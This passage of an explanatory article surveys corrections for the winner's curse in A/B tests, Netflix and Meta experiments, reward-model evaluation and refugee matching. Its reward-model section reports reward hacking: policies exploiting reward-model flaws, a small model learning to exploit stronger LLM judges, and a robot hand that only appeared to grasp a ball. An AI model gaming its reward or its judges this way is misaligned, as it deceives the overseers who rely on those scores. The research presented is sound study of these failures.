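A company can measure the total gain directly by keeping a small group of users on the old version. According to Statsig's *Don't be a Holdout holdout*, most product teams on Facebook's main app set aside 1–5% of users at the start of each half-year. At the end, they compare these users with everyone else to measure the combined effect of the features they launched. They then release the group and start a new one.

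If the holdout users take no part in the tests, their behaviour can't influence which features the company launches, so the comparison is close to an ideal second measure. But the comparison is noisy. With a million users, a 1% holdout and an order rate of 10%, the standard error is about 3 orders per 1,000 users, five times as large as in a test that splits the same users equally. The holdout users also miss six months of improvements.

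A holdout usually shows a smaller gain than the sum of the tests, partly because of the winner's curse. Eppo, which sells software for A/B tests, points out that users may also react to a feature because it is new and then lose interest. Features can also partly cancel each other out, although Eppo considers such interactions rare. These effects are real changes in value, so a company that attributes the whole gap to the winner's curse will overestimate it.

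### Five corrections on one example

Suppose an online shop tests two designs for its checkout page, A and B, on 10,000 visitors each. About one visitor in ten places an order, so a design's score, in orders per 1,000 visitors, has a standard error of 3. The shop also splits the visitors at random into two halves.

| Design | First half | Second half | All visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 107 | 103 | 105 |
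| B | 99 | 105 | 102 |

The shop launches A and wants to know how many orders per 1,000 visitors to expect from it. The raw score of 105 is probably too high.

The most direct correction is to rerun the test by showing A to 10,000 new visitors. If 101 in 1,000 of them order, that rate is the new estimate, with the same standard error as the old one but no selection bias.

Sample splitting needs no extra visitors. The shop chooses on the first half of the data, where A leads by 107 to 99, and takes A's score in the second half, 103, as the estimate. The standard error rises to 4.2 because the estimate uses only 5,000 visitors. The shop is also more likely to choose the wrong design. If A is really three orders better than B, the shop picks B 24% of the time when it chooses on all the data and 31% of the time when it chooses on half.

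Cross-fitting recovers some of this lost precision by swapping the halves and averaging the results. In the second half B leads A by 105 to 103, and B's score in the first half is 99. Averaging that with A's 103 gives 101. Like the score from nested cross-validation, this average estimates how well a way of choosing works on average. It is not really an estimate for either design, because it combines one for A with one for B.

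A fourth method, from the economists Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, uses the fact that A could only have won by scoring more than 102. For any supposed true value of A, one can calculate how its scores would be distributed on the occasions when it beat 102. The estimate is the true value that would put A's actual score exactly in the middle of that distribution, so it solves

P(score > 105 | score > 102) = 1/2.

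The answer is 104.1. MIT's *How to avoid a “winner's curse” for social programs* explains that such an estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. But it can fall far below the winner's score when the runner-up's score is close. If B had scored 104.7, the estimate for A would be about 84, more than 20 orders below A's score. Andrews and his co-authors therefore also offer a hybrid, which keeps the estimate within a range that almost certainly contains the true value. With the settings Berman, Zhang and Zhao use in the study below, the hybrid estimate in this example would be about 96.

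Shrinkage needs information about other designs. Suppose earlier designs for this page had true values averaging 100, with a standard deviation of 3. This equals the standard error, so the formula for the normal case halves A's lead over that average and gives an estimate of 102.5. A shop without such records can estimate the spread of true values from the two scores it has. They differ by less than noise alone would typically produce, so the estimated spread is zero and the estimate for both designs is their average, 103.5.

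The next table shows how the methods would do over many repetitions if the two designs were equally good. The shrinkage row uses the version that estimates the spread from the two scores.

| Estimate | Value in the example | Average bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 105 | +1.7 | 3.0 |
| Rerun on new visitors | 101 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Sample splitting | 103 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Cross-fitting | 101 | 0 | 3.4 |
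| Conditional on winning | 104.1 | Right in the median | No finite value |
| Shrinkage | 103.5 | +0.6 | 2.4 |

The raw score and the rerun have the same typical error, but when the shop adds up many launches, the raw score's errors accumulate instead of cancelling out as the rerun's do. The conditional estimate has no finite typical error because it can fall without limit when the winner barely beats the runner-up.

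If A is truly three orders better than B, the chosen design's raw score overestimates its true value by 1.3 on average. The cross-fitted estimate is 0.2 too low, because choosing with half the data picks the better design less often than choosing with all of it.

### Comparing the corrections in simulations

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, ran a much broader comparison. They separated three things a company might want to know: the value of the design it launched, the value of the best design in the test, and the smallest possible loss from launching the wrong one, which they call regret.

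They simulated tests of two designs with 20 to 100 participants in total and ran each setting 20,000 times. The gap between the designs ranged from zero to one standard deviation of individual outcomes. They included the methods above and two others.

- The bootstrap correction draws many random resamples from the test data and picks the winner in each. It measures how far the winner's score in the resample exceeds its score in the original data, and subtracts the average excess from the real winner's score.
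- Empirical likelihood produces an interval without assuming that outcomes are normal. Berman and colleagues developed a version that first checks whether the designs are nearly tied and adjusts the width of the interval accordingly.

The table summarises their recommendations. Bias and error refer to the estimate, and coverage is how often a 95% interval contains the true value.

| Gap between designs | Lowest bias | Lowest squared error | Best coverage |
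|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap correction | Sample splitting |
| 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations | Cross-fitting or bootstrap correction | Shrinkage or raw score | Empirical likelihood or the hybrid |
| 0.8 or more | Raw score | Raw score | Raw score |

When one design is far ahead, there is little bias to correct, so the corrections mostly add noise. Choosing by the raw score on all the data gave the lowest regret whenever the designs differed, which agrees with Garrabrant's advice to keep choosing the option with the highest proxy value.

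Cross-fitting has low bias, but its confidence intervals are poor in small samples. In the checkout example with two equal designs, the two half-sample estimates are positively correlated, because both tend to be high when the halves pick the same design and low when they pick different ones. The usual formula treats the estimates as independent and gives a standard error of 3.0. The real standard error is 3.4, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 92% of the time.

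Berman and colleagues then matched a simulation to data from Optimizely, a commercial platform for A/B tests. Each simulated test had 5,700 visitors and between two and ten variants, 82% of which had no effect. With two variants, the average gap between them was only about one and a half standard errors, so which one won was often due to chance.

Cross-fitting had the lowest bias with few variants, and shrinkage and the bootstrap became more competitive as the number grew. Shrinkage had the smallest squared error with few variants, and the bootstrap had the smallest with many. Empirical likelihood and the methods of Andrews et al. gave intervals with nearly the right coverage throughout.

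These rankings account only for sampling error. In every simulation the winning variant keeps the same true effect after launch, so the results don't show how the methods compare when a feature's novelty wears off. Detecting that change in effect would require a later test or a holdout.

### Cross-validation at Netflix

Netflix runs thousands of A/B tests a year and uses fixed decision rules to choose what to launch based on the results. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which rule would have produced the largest total gain over past tests. Here the candidates are the rules, and the winner's curse affects each rule's estimated gain.

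The company ultimately cares about a slow, noisy outcome, such as whether subscribers stay, so its rules rely on a faster proxy, such as how much people watch. People who watch a lot also tend to stay, whichever version they see. If a test group happens to have many of these people, both its proxy and its retention will look good. The two measurements share error, as in the example of the two multiple-choice tests, so choosing launches by the proxy inflates the estimated gain in retention.

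Chou and colleagues use cross-validation to choose a version on some users and evaluate it on others. They split the users in each past test into parts, called folds, and apply the decision rule to all but one. In the remaining fold, they measure how the chosen version did on the company's main outcome. They average the results over all folds and tests.

The decision and the evaluation now use different people, so the shared error disappears. A small negative bias remains because the rule is applied to less data than it would be in practice. Using more folds reduces this bias.

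Chou and colleagues derive the size of both biases for a rule that launches a feature whenever its estimated effect on the proxy is positive. The true gain is proportional to the covariance between a feature's true effects on the proxy and on the main outcome. The raw estimate is proportional to that covariance plus the covariance of the errors. In their simulation's default setup, with a million users in each group, the two covariances are equal, so the raw estimate is twice the true gain. The cross-validated estimate is 23% too low with two folds and 3.5% too low with ten.

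Running more tests of the same size makes the raw estimate more precise but does not reduce its bias, which depends on the number of users in each test. The bias can also lead a company to choose the wrong proxy. For example, active users tend both to click on clickbait and to stay, so clicks can look like a good proxy even if adding more clickbait persuades nobody to stay.

Chou and colleagues used the method to evaluate three launch rules on 123 past Netflix tests. The existing rule was to launch the version with the largest statistically significant gain on the old proxy. The second rule was to do the same with a new proxy. The third was to launch the version with the largest gain on the new proxy, provided that its gain on either proxy was significant.

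The third rule did far better than the second on the raw estimates, but the two did about equally well under cross-validation. Both did better than the existing rule. Netflix adopted the third, which would have increased the total gain by an estimated 33%.

The estimate is uncertain. The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, depending on the number of folds, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Chou and colleagues also tried other rules that they don't report, so the winner's curse may have inflated the 33% somewhat. Netflix had also built the new proxy from past experiments, and if these included some of the 123, users in the left-out folds had already influenced the rule. Tests that Netflix ran after adopting the rule would provide a cleaner check. The case for the third rule rested partly on its low cost, which can make it reasonable for a company to adopt a change on weaker evidence.

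### Hybrid shrinkage at Meta

Shrinkage suits companies that have run many tests, because they can use past results to estimate how widely true effects vary. In *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner's curse”*, Gelman responds to a question about a blog post by Shen. He says the right approach is a multilevel model, which estimates the spread of true effects and the effect of each feature together.

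The simplest version, global shrinkage, assumes that the true effects of all tests come from one normal distribution. Kessler proves that if the distribution's mean and variance are right, the estimated total effect of the launched features is unbiased and its intervals have the right coverage.

Global shrinkage does badly if a few features have very large effects. If the true effects and the errors both have variance 1, global shrinkage halves every estimate, so it turns an estimate of 6 into 3 even if the feature really is exceptional.

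Mudd and colleagues, who work at Meta, let the amount of shrinkage depend on the estimate itself. If τ is the usual variance of true effects, σ² is the error variance and U is the estimated effect, their hybrid method multiplies U by

v / (v + σ²), with v = (U² + τ)/4.

With τ and σ² both equal to 1, it shrinks an estimate of 2 to 1.11, close to the 1.00 from global shrinkage, but shrinks an estimate of 6 only to 5.41. The amount it subtracts goes to zero as the estimate grows.

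In simulations where the assumed distribution was correct, global shrinkage was unbiased and had the smallest error. Mudd and colleagues then violated the assumptions by giving the true effects a different mean, giving them heavy tails, or launching features on two metrics while analysing only one. Hybrid shrinkage had lower bias and smaller squared error than the raw estimate in all three cases. With very heavy tails, global shrinkage did worse than no correction. When the launch depended on a second metric, hybrid shrinkage had less bias than global shrinkage but a larger squared error, and its intervals were wider than necessary.

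In the simulations, the true effects are heavy-tailed and the errors are normal. If the errors were heavy-tailed instead, the largest estimates would be the least trustworthy, and the hybrid method would leave them almost unchanged.

Mudd and colleagues also used 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. They compared each method's estimate from the original experiment with the result of the repeat. An earlier version of the work by Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), also titled *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports the coverage of the 90% intervals.

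| Method | Average absolute error (× 1,000) | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 1.280 | 92% |
| Global shrinkage | 1.121 | 91% |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 1.012 | 91% |

Hybrid shrinkage reduced the error by 21%. No method can predict the noise in the second experiment, so the improvement relative to the true effects may be larger. The intervals did not improve, but they had little room to. Strong selection would have pushed the coverage of the raw intervals well below 90%, so the winner's curse was probably small in these experiments. The experiments show that shrinkage makes estimates more accurate, but they are a weak test of how well it corrects for selection. The comparison also leaves out sample splitting and cross-fitting.

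### The dispute over holding data back

A Bayesian can object to holding back any data. As Mudd and colleagues recount, Philip Dawid argued in 1994 that a Bayesian estimate needs no special adjustment for selection. Once the shop knows that A scored 105, learning that it launched A because of that score adds no information about A's true value, so withholding data only makes the estimate worse. In the checkout example, if the assumed distribution of true values is right, the shrunken estimate from all the visitors has a typical error of 2.1, compared with 4.2 for the score from the second half alone.

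The argument requires the feature to be a fresh draw from the assumed distribution in each test. Mudd and colleagues give a case where this fails. A company tests the same change to its recommendation system many times and analyses only the tests that met the launch threshold. The change has one fixed effect, and the excluded tests would have lowered the estimate, so the analysis must account for the selection.

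The economists Frank Schorfheide and Kenneth Wolpin defend holding data back on different grounds. They accept that an honest analyst loses information by doing so. But analysts who can see all the data may adjust their models until they fit, and the people who rely on the results can't tell which models were tuned this way. Holding data back limits how much an analyst can gain from tuning.

In the checkout example, the shrunken estimate for A is 100.5 if the true values of designs are assumed to have a standard deviation of 1, 102.5 if it is 3, and 104.5 if it is 9. An analyst whose bonus depends on the reported gain could choose the widest distribution and defend it as the most cautious assumption. A single rerun with a standard error of 3 would not expose the overstatement, but reruns of 100 similar winners would show its average to within about 0.4 orders.

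The studies at Netflix and Meta support parts of both positions. Shrinkage using all the data gave the smallest error in many of Berman and colleagues' simulations, and it beat the raw estimates at Meta. The Bayesian objection is therefore right about accuracy when the assumed distribution is roughly correct. But Mudd and colleagues found in simulations that shrinkage with a wrong distribution can be worse than no correction. In repeated experiments, they also found that the hybrid version did better than the global one. At Netflix, evaluating on left-out users changed the comparison between two rules that the raw data had ranked clearly.

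Neither study measured how analysts behave, so neither directly tests Schorfheide and Wolpin's claim about incentives. An analyst can also tune a model to the held-out data by trying several versions and reporting the best.

The two positions conflict less if a company withholds data to check its method rather than to estimate every feature. It could fix its shrinkage formula in advance, rerun a random sample of the winners, and compare the average result with the forecast. It can then add the new data to its estimates, as a Bayesian would want. The remaining drawback is that the reruns take up traffic the company could have used to test new features.

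## Reward models: checking one learned judge against another

A language model can write thousands of answers to the same question, too many for people to rate, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. The reward model's score is the first measure, and the true value V of an answer is how good people would judge it to be. Researchers often use another reward model's score as the second measure. This takes little work, but the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

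### How a reward model scores answers

To produce training data, people read a question with two answers and pick the better one. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores predict these picks, using the same Bradley–Terry formula that Arena applies to votes. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so researchers must give two reward models a common zero before comparing them, for example by subtracting each model's average score on a fixed set of answers.

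A reward model's errors often follow a pattern. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives an example about American elections, in which its reward models strongly favoured a subtly wrong answer that claimed to report a Google search over one that admitted not knowing.

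### Selecting answers and retraining the model

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection. The language model writes n answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward model score. The language model doesn't change, so this is pure selection, like hiring the top scorer among 100 applicants.

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. After many rounds, the model may write answers quite unlike the ones people compared. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) point out that a reward model can be accurate on its training data and still lead to bad behaviour after this shift. In their simulations of small artificial environments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments.

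Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was under the original model. An answer that outscores a share F of the model's answers is selected only if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, so its probability is multiplied by n · F^(n−1), which is never more than n. If one answer in a million exploits a flaw in the reward model, best-of-64 will return such answers at most 64 times in a million. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and can make them common.

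Researchers measure the shift by the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each has become. For best-of-n, ln F averages −1/n over the winners, so

KL = ln n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives a KL divergence of 3.2 for best-of-64 and 10 for best-of-60,000. In a post on Goodhart's law, OpenAI reports that its reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 before the true objective began to fall. Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the model closer to its starting point.

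### Splitting the comparisons in half

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea of a test set to reward models. They split their human comparisons in half and trained one reward model on each half. They then trained language models by reinforcement learning against the first reward model and scored the results with both.

The two scores agreed closely for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first reward model gave a higher average score than the second. The gap measures the part of the first model's error that the second does not share.

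The researchers used seven sizes of network, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). In one set of runs, every language model trained against a reward model of the largest size. In the other, each trained against a reward model of its own size. The two scores eventually diverged in all cases, but language models trained against small reward models ended up scoring poorly on the largest judge. Bai and colleagues conclude that larger reward models are more robust. Some of the advantage could come from shared errors, however, because the largest reward model used for training and the largest judge were the same size and had similar training.

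They warn that the test is not conclusive, since both reward models may fail in the same way. The two models learned from different comparisons, but all the comparisons came from the same pool of crowdworkers and the same kinds of conversation. The models' agreement before 150,000 samples is therefore only weak evidence that there was no overstatement up to then. The gap after that point is still good evidence of overstatement.

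Bai and colleagues also collected fresh human ratings for a later series of models. Crowdworkers compared versions of a model from different points in its training, and the reward model significantly overestimated the gains. The reward model had scored single replies to prepared conversations, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the models. When the researchers applied the reward model to those same conversations, a significant part of the overestimate disappeared. The rest could reflect errors in the reward model or the difficulty of putting pairwise preferences on a single scale.

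### A reward model in place of the true value

Human ratings are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with an OpenAI reward model with 6 billion parameters. They treated its score, the gold score, as the true value. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They set aside 10% of the pairs for validation and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a language model against each of these proxies and tracked its gold score.

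#### Estimating the value of best-of-n

For each n, the researchers needed the average gold score of the answer with the highest proxy score. The estimator OpenAI developed for its question-answering model WebGPT calculates this using every possible subset of n answers at once. Repeatedly drawing n answers and keeping the best would waste most of the answers.

Draw N answers and rank them by proxy score, from 1 for the worst to N for the best. The answer with rank i wins a subset of size n if the other n − 1 members all rank below it. Its share of the wins is therefore

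w(i) = C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The estimate is the sum of w(i) times the gold score of answer i. Every subset is a fair trial of best-of-n, so the average over all subsets is unbiased.

The same method works with human ratings. Suppose people rate four answers at 6, 8, 5 and 3, listed from the highest proxy score to the lowest. Of the six pairs, the first answer has the higher proxy score in three, the second in two and the third in one, so the estimate for best-of-2 is (3 × 6 + 2 × 8 + 5)/6 = 6.5. The same ratings give 5.5 for a single answer, 6.5 for best-of-3 and 6 for best-of-4. The best-of-4 estimate depends on only one answer, so it is the noisiest.

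The ratings must not influence the ranking. If a developer also uses these estimates to pick the best n, the highest estimate will tend to be too high because of the winner's curse.

#### The fitted curves

As optimisation increased, the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and R for the gain in gold score over the original model, these formulas fitted the results:

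- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions for n up to 60,000. The formula peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is half of what the linear term αd alone would give.

The exact shape of the second curve is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the curve's formula on methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. It fitted well, but a quadratic in d had a similar error.

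Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, but reached a higher peak gold score. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score declined less. A larger language model made little difference to the gap between proxy and gold scores.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found a similar pattern with human comparisons. They trained a chat model against T5 reward models of three sizes and scored it with a larger T5 reward model. The table gives the larger model's average score. A smaller KL penalty lets the chat model move further from its starting point.

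| KL penalty | 220 million parameters | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.48 | 1.59 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.83 | 2.02 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 1.51 | 2.32 |

With the smallest reward model, the score collapsed at a penalty that gave the best result in the table for the largest one.

#### How much of the loss is regressional

If proxy scores and their errors are normally distributed, regressional Goodhart alone can't make the gold score peak and then fall. The best of n answers has a proxy score roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above average, and this lead grows nearly in proportion to d. The expected gain in true value is a fixed fraction of that lead, so it should also rise in a nearly straight line, but less steeply.

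Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the difference between the slope of the proxy score and the formula's α to regressional Goodhart. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, as the reward model scores answers unlike those it learned from. This is an interpretation, because the experiment doesn't measure the two effects separately. A straight line fitted the proxy scores poorly, so their slope is not well defined. Heavy-tailed errors could also make the gold score fall.

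The distinction matters when developers collect fresh comparisons. Suppose they train a new reward model k times during reinforcement learning, so that the language model moves a distance of d/k against each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

k · (d/k) · (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

The new reward models add βd ln k but leave αd unchanged, so they don't remove the regressional shortfall. Bai and colleagues updated their reward models about once a week. In a controlled comparison with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained with some of the newer comparisons. But comparisons used to train the next reward model can no longer serve as a second measure for checking it.

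#### How many comparisons the selection can use

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For a simplified model with normally distributed gold scores, they prove that the expected gain is at most

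σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of gold scores, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given question. Selecting harder raises the limit only until the comparisons run out of information. Even squaring a large number of comparisons raises the second limit by only about 41%.

In the experiments, the highest gold score grew roughly in line with √(ln M), although ln M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues report the n with the highest estimated gold score, so the reported peaks may be slightly too high. Their limit levels off without falling, so it can explain why gains stop but not why the gold score declines.

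### When the second judge shares the first one's errors

The gold score has no error in these experiments because it defines the true value, but a judge used in place of people has errors, and some of them may match those of the reward model it is checking. Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much this overlap depends on pretraining, the stage in which a network learns from a large body of text before it is trained on comparisons.

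The researchers pretrained five T5 networks of each size, differing only in the random seed that set their starting weights and their sample of the pretraining text. They then turned each network into five reward models by training it on the same comparisons with different seeds. One reward model picked the best of n summaries of a Reddit post, and the others scored its choice. The table shows the average scores for the largest networks.

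| Summaries to choose from | Reward model that chose | Judges with the same pretraining | Judges with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

When the reward model chose from 64 summaries, judges with different pretraining scored its choice 0.53 points lower than the reward model did. Judges with the same pretraining scored it only 0.25 points lower, so they missed just over half of the overstatement that the others detected. Across both tasks (summaries and chat answers) and all three network sizes, they missed 41% to 73% of it at the largest n. The full overstatement is probably larger, because even the judges with different pretraining had learned from the same comparisons as the reward model.

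Accuracy on ordinary test data did not reveal how much the models disagreed. The largest summary-scoring models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points across models. But when choosing from 64 summaries, two models with different pretraining picked the same one only 26% of the time, and two with the same pretraining did so 43% of the time.

Eisenstein and colleagues point out that Anthropic's split-data test may have understated the problem, because both of its reward models were built from networks pretrained on the same data. More recently, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma, two families of language models. The differences remained when the researchers controlled for the source and amount of the preference data.

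#### Averaging several reward models

Averaging the scores of several reward models would cancel most of their errors if those errors were independent. Eisenstein and colleagues tried averaging groups of five. A single large reward model's pick from 64 summaries beat the original model's summary 85.3% of the time, according to the larger T5 judge. Averaging five models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90%.

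Averaging the five reward models did not remove the errors that all of them shared. After reinforcement learning on the chat task, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the researchers trained a model to keep summaries factual, it wrote short ones that left out numbers. The reward models agreed about all of these outputs, so their agreement was not evidence that the outputs were good.

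The larger T5 judge had learned from the same comparisons, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a judge that had not seen them, Google's PaLM 2. With it, they found more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the answers worse. PaLM 2 was not fully independent on the chat task, because there it was judging a small version of itself.

### Separate judges in recent studies

Several recent studies use a judge from another model family. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a Qwen model acted as a caregiver in conversations, and a larger Qwen model supplied the reward. The researchers worried that training might favour phrases typical of Qwen models over good care, so they scored the final model again with both the Qwen judge and DeepSeek-V3.2 and measured how well the two agreed. Using DeepSeek is a better check than using a second Qwen judge, but agreement can't rule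 out a bias that both judges share.

A stronger judge may not be independent of the judge it is checking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained language models using other language models as judges. With enough training, the relatively weak Llama-3.1-8B learned patterns that exploited weaknesses in stronger judges, including gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. A researcher who used one of these judges as the second measure could mistake a shared error for a real improvement.

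A biased judge can still be useful for comparing reward models. *EnGRICH* (2026) trained the same Qwen model under four conditions that differed only in the reward model, then scored all four versions with the same independent evaluators. If an evaluator overrates all four by the same amount, the bias cancels in the comparison, but not if one reward model shares more of the evaluator's preferences than another.

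Small samples are another problem. *Reward Auditor* (2025) compared models trained against different reward models by asking GPT-5 to judge their answers to 100 random prompts. For two equally good models, the win rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, even if GPT-5 judges perfectly.

Human ratings can be a more independent check on a reward model than scores from another language model. The *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that explains its recommendations and whose reward model started as a copy of its automatic judge. Scores from that judge would have been a poor check on the reward model, but the researchers also had people rate the explanations. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises evaluating the final system with held-out human judgements.

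But the reward model learned from human choices, so people may share its errors too. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that only appeared to grasp a ball. New raters who saw the hand from the same angle could make the same mistake. If V is whether the hand holds the ball, the second measure should check that directly.

*CriticHack* (2026) recommends this approach for robots, using outcome measurements that don't depend on the reward. One reward model it examined, Robometer, recognised the task but not which object the instruction named, so it could give a high score to a robot that performed the right action on the wrong object. A record of which object moved would show the mistake.

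## Refugee matching: when splitting the data does not remove the bias

A resettlement agency often decides which city newly arrived refugees will live in. The choice can affect whether they find work, and the best city for one refugee may not be the best for another. An agency can train a model on data about past refugees to predict each new arrival's chance of finding work in each city. An algorithm then assigns people to cities to maximize total predicted employment without exceeding any city's capacity.

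The agency also wants to know how much this assignment would raise employment. In an A/B test, a company observes users of both versions, so it can split its data or use other simple corrections. But nobody can observe the same refugee in two cities, and most past refugees lived in a different city from the one the algorithm would have picked. Researchers usually use a model to predict the missing outcomes. Even if they use a second model trained on separate data, the estimate can be too high, because both models can make the same mistake.

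### Two ways to estimate the gain

Here the candidates are the possible assignments, the true value V is the employment rate an assignment would produce, and the first measure is the rate the model predicts.

Model-based evaluation takes the average of a model's predictions for the proposed cities. Inverse probability weighting (IPW) is a model-free method, which uses only real outcomes. It counts only the refugees whose actual city happens to match the proposed one, and gives more weight to those who were less likely to be there. For refugee i, let c(i) be the actual city, g(i) the proposed city, and p(i) the probability with which the agency sent her to c(i). Let Y(i) be one if she found work and zero otherwise. With N refugees, the estimate is

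(1/N) · Σ 1{c(i) = g(i)} · Y(i)/p(i).

Suppose a lottery sent each of four refugees to city A or city B with equal probability.

| Refugee | Actual city | Proposed city | Found work | Predicted chance in proposed city | Contribution to IPW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | Yes | 80% | 2 |
| 2 | A | B | No | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | B | A | No | 60% | 0 |
| 4 | B | B | No | 70% | 0 |

One of the four refugees found work, so the actual employment rate was 25%. The model-based estimate for the proposed assignment is the average prediction, 65%. IPW uses only refugees 1 and 4, whose proposed and actual assignments match, and counts each double because the chance of a match was one half. Its estimate is (2 + 0)/4, or 50%.

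IPW is unbiased because a refugee who had probability p of landing in her proposed city counts 1/p times if she landed there and zero times otherwise, which averages to once. This requires that refugees were placed at random with known probabilities, and that each had some chance of landing in her proposed city. One refugee's placement also must not affect another's chance of finding work, and nobody may have used these refugees' outcomes to produce the proposed assignment.

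The drawback is that the estimate is noisy. If refugee 4 had found work too, the estimate would have been 100%. With 43 equally likely cities, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would match. If a third of refugees find work, the standard error would be about 12 percentage points, so even a large gain would be hard to detect.

### A simulation in which no assignment can help

Kirk Bansak, Jens Hainmueller and colleagues proposed this kind of matching in *Science* in 2018, using data from the United States and Switzerland. Narges Ahani and colleagues developed a similar tool for an American agency in 2021. Both teams used model-based evaluation and estimated gains of 22% to 75% of the existing employment rate.

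Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, tested whether the method could appear to produce such gains when there were none. They simulated refugees with the ages, education, countries of origin and other characteristics that Bansak's team had reported for the United States, and placed them at random in 43 locations of realistic size. Half of each refugee's chance of finding work depended on her characteristics and half on the location, with no interaction between the two.

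Without an interaction between refugee and location, no assignment can raise expected employment when every location is full. Suppose two refugees have personal scores of 0.6 and 0.2, and two cities with one place each have scores of 0.4 and 0.2. A refugee's chance of work is the average of her score and her city's. If the stronger refugee goes to the better city, the chances are 50% and 20%. If the two swap cities, the chances are 40% and 30%. The expected number of jobs is 0.7 either way.

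In each run, the researchers trained a model on 33,000 refugees, optimised the assignment of 1,000 new ones and estimated the gain. They tried three types of model. LASSO regression, which Ahani's team had used, sets weak effects to zero. Honest random forests average many decision trees and use separate data to build the trees and to make their predictions. Gradient-boosted trees, which Bansak's team had used, add up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

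They also repeated a check from Ahani's team, in which 250 models, each trained on a random resample of the training data, evaluate the same assignment.

| Type of model | Gain according to the model that made the assignment | Gain according to models trained on resamples |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO regression | Moderate | At least as large |
| Honest random forests | Moderate | Mostly gone |
| Gradient-boosted trees | Very large, around 60% | Smaller but still large |

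The true gain was zero in every case. IPW was right on average, but its estimates varied too much to be useful. The simulation shows that model-based evaluation can produce estimated gains as large as the published ones when the true gain is zero, but Bastani and colleagues say it doesn't prove that the real assignments are ineffective. They also warn against using these results to rank the types of model, because other settings of the simulation gave larger biases for LASSO and the random forests.

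They describe refugee matching as a "medium data" problem. Data on about 30,000 past refugees are enough to train a model that looks accurate, but not enough for inverse probability weighting (IPW) to estimate the assignment's value precisely. The unbiased IPW estimate is therefore too noisy to reveal the bias in the model's precise-looking estimate.

### How researchers defend model-based estimates

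To find out how common the method is, Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of papers in the journal *Management Science*. A language model screened 875 titles and abstracts, and the researchers read the 111 papers that it marked as possibly relevant. They found 55 papers that estimated a model from data, used it to optimise a decision and claimed an improvement. Of these, 53 used model-based evaluation. Thirty-five of the 53 evaluated the decision with the same model that had produced it, and only nine of the 53 gave a confidence interval for the gain.

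The survey covers one journal and selects papers that advertise an improvement, so it can't show how common the method is elsewhere. It also doesn't show how much any of the 53 papers overstated its gain. But many of them gave no reason for trusting the estimate, and Bastani and colleagues argue that the usual reasons are insufficient:

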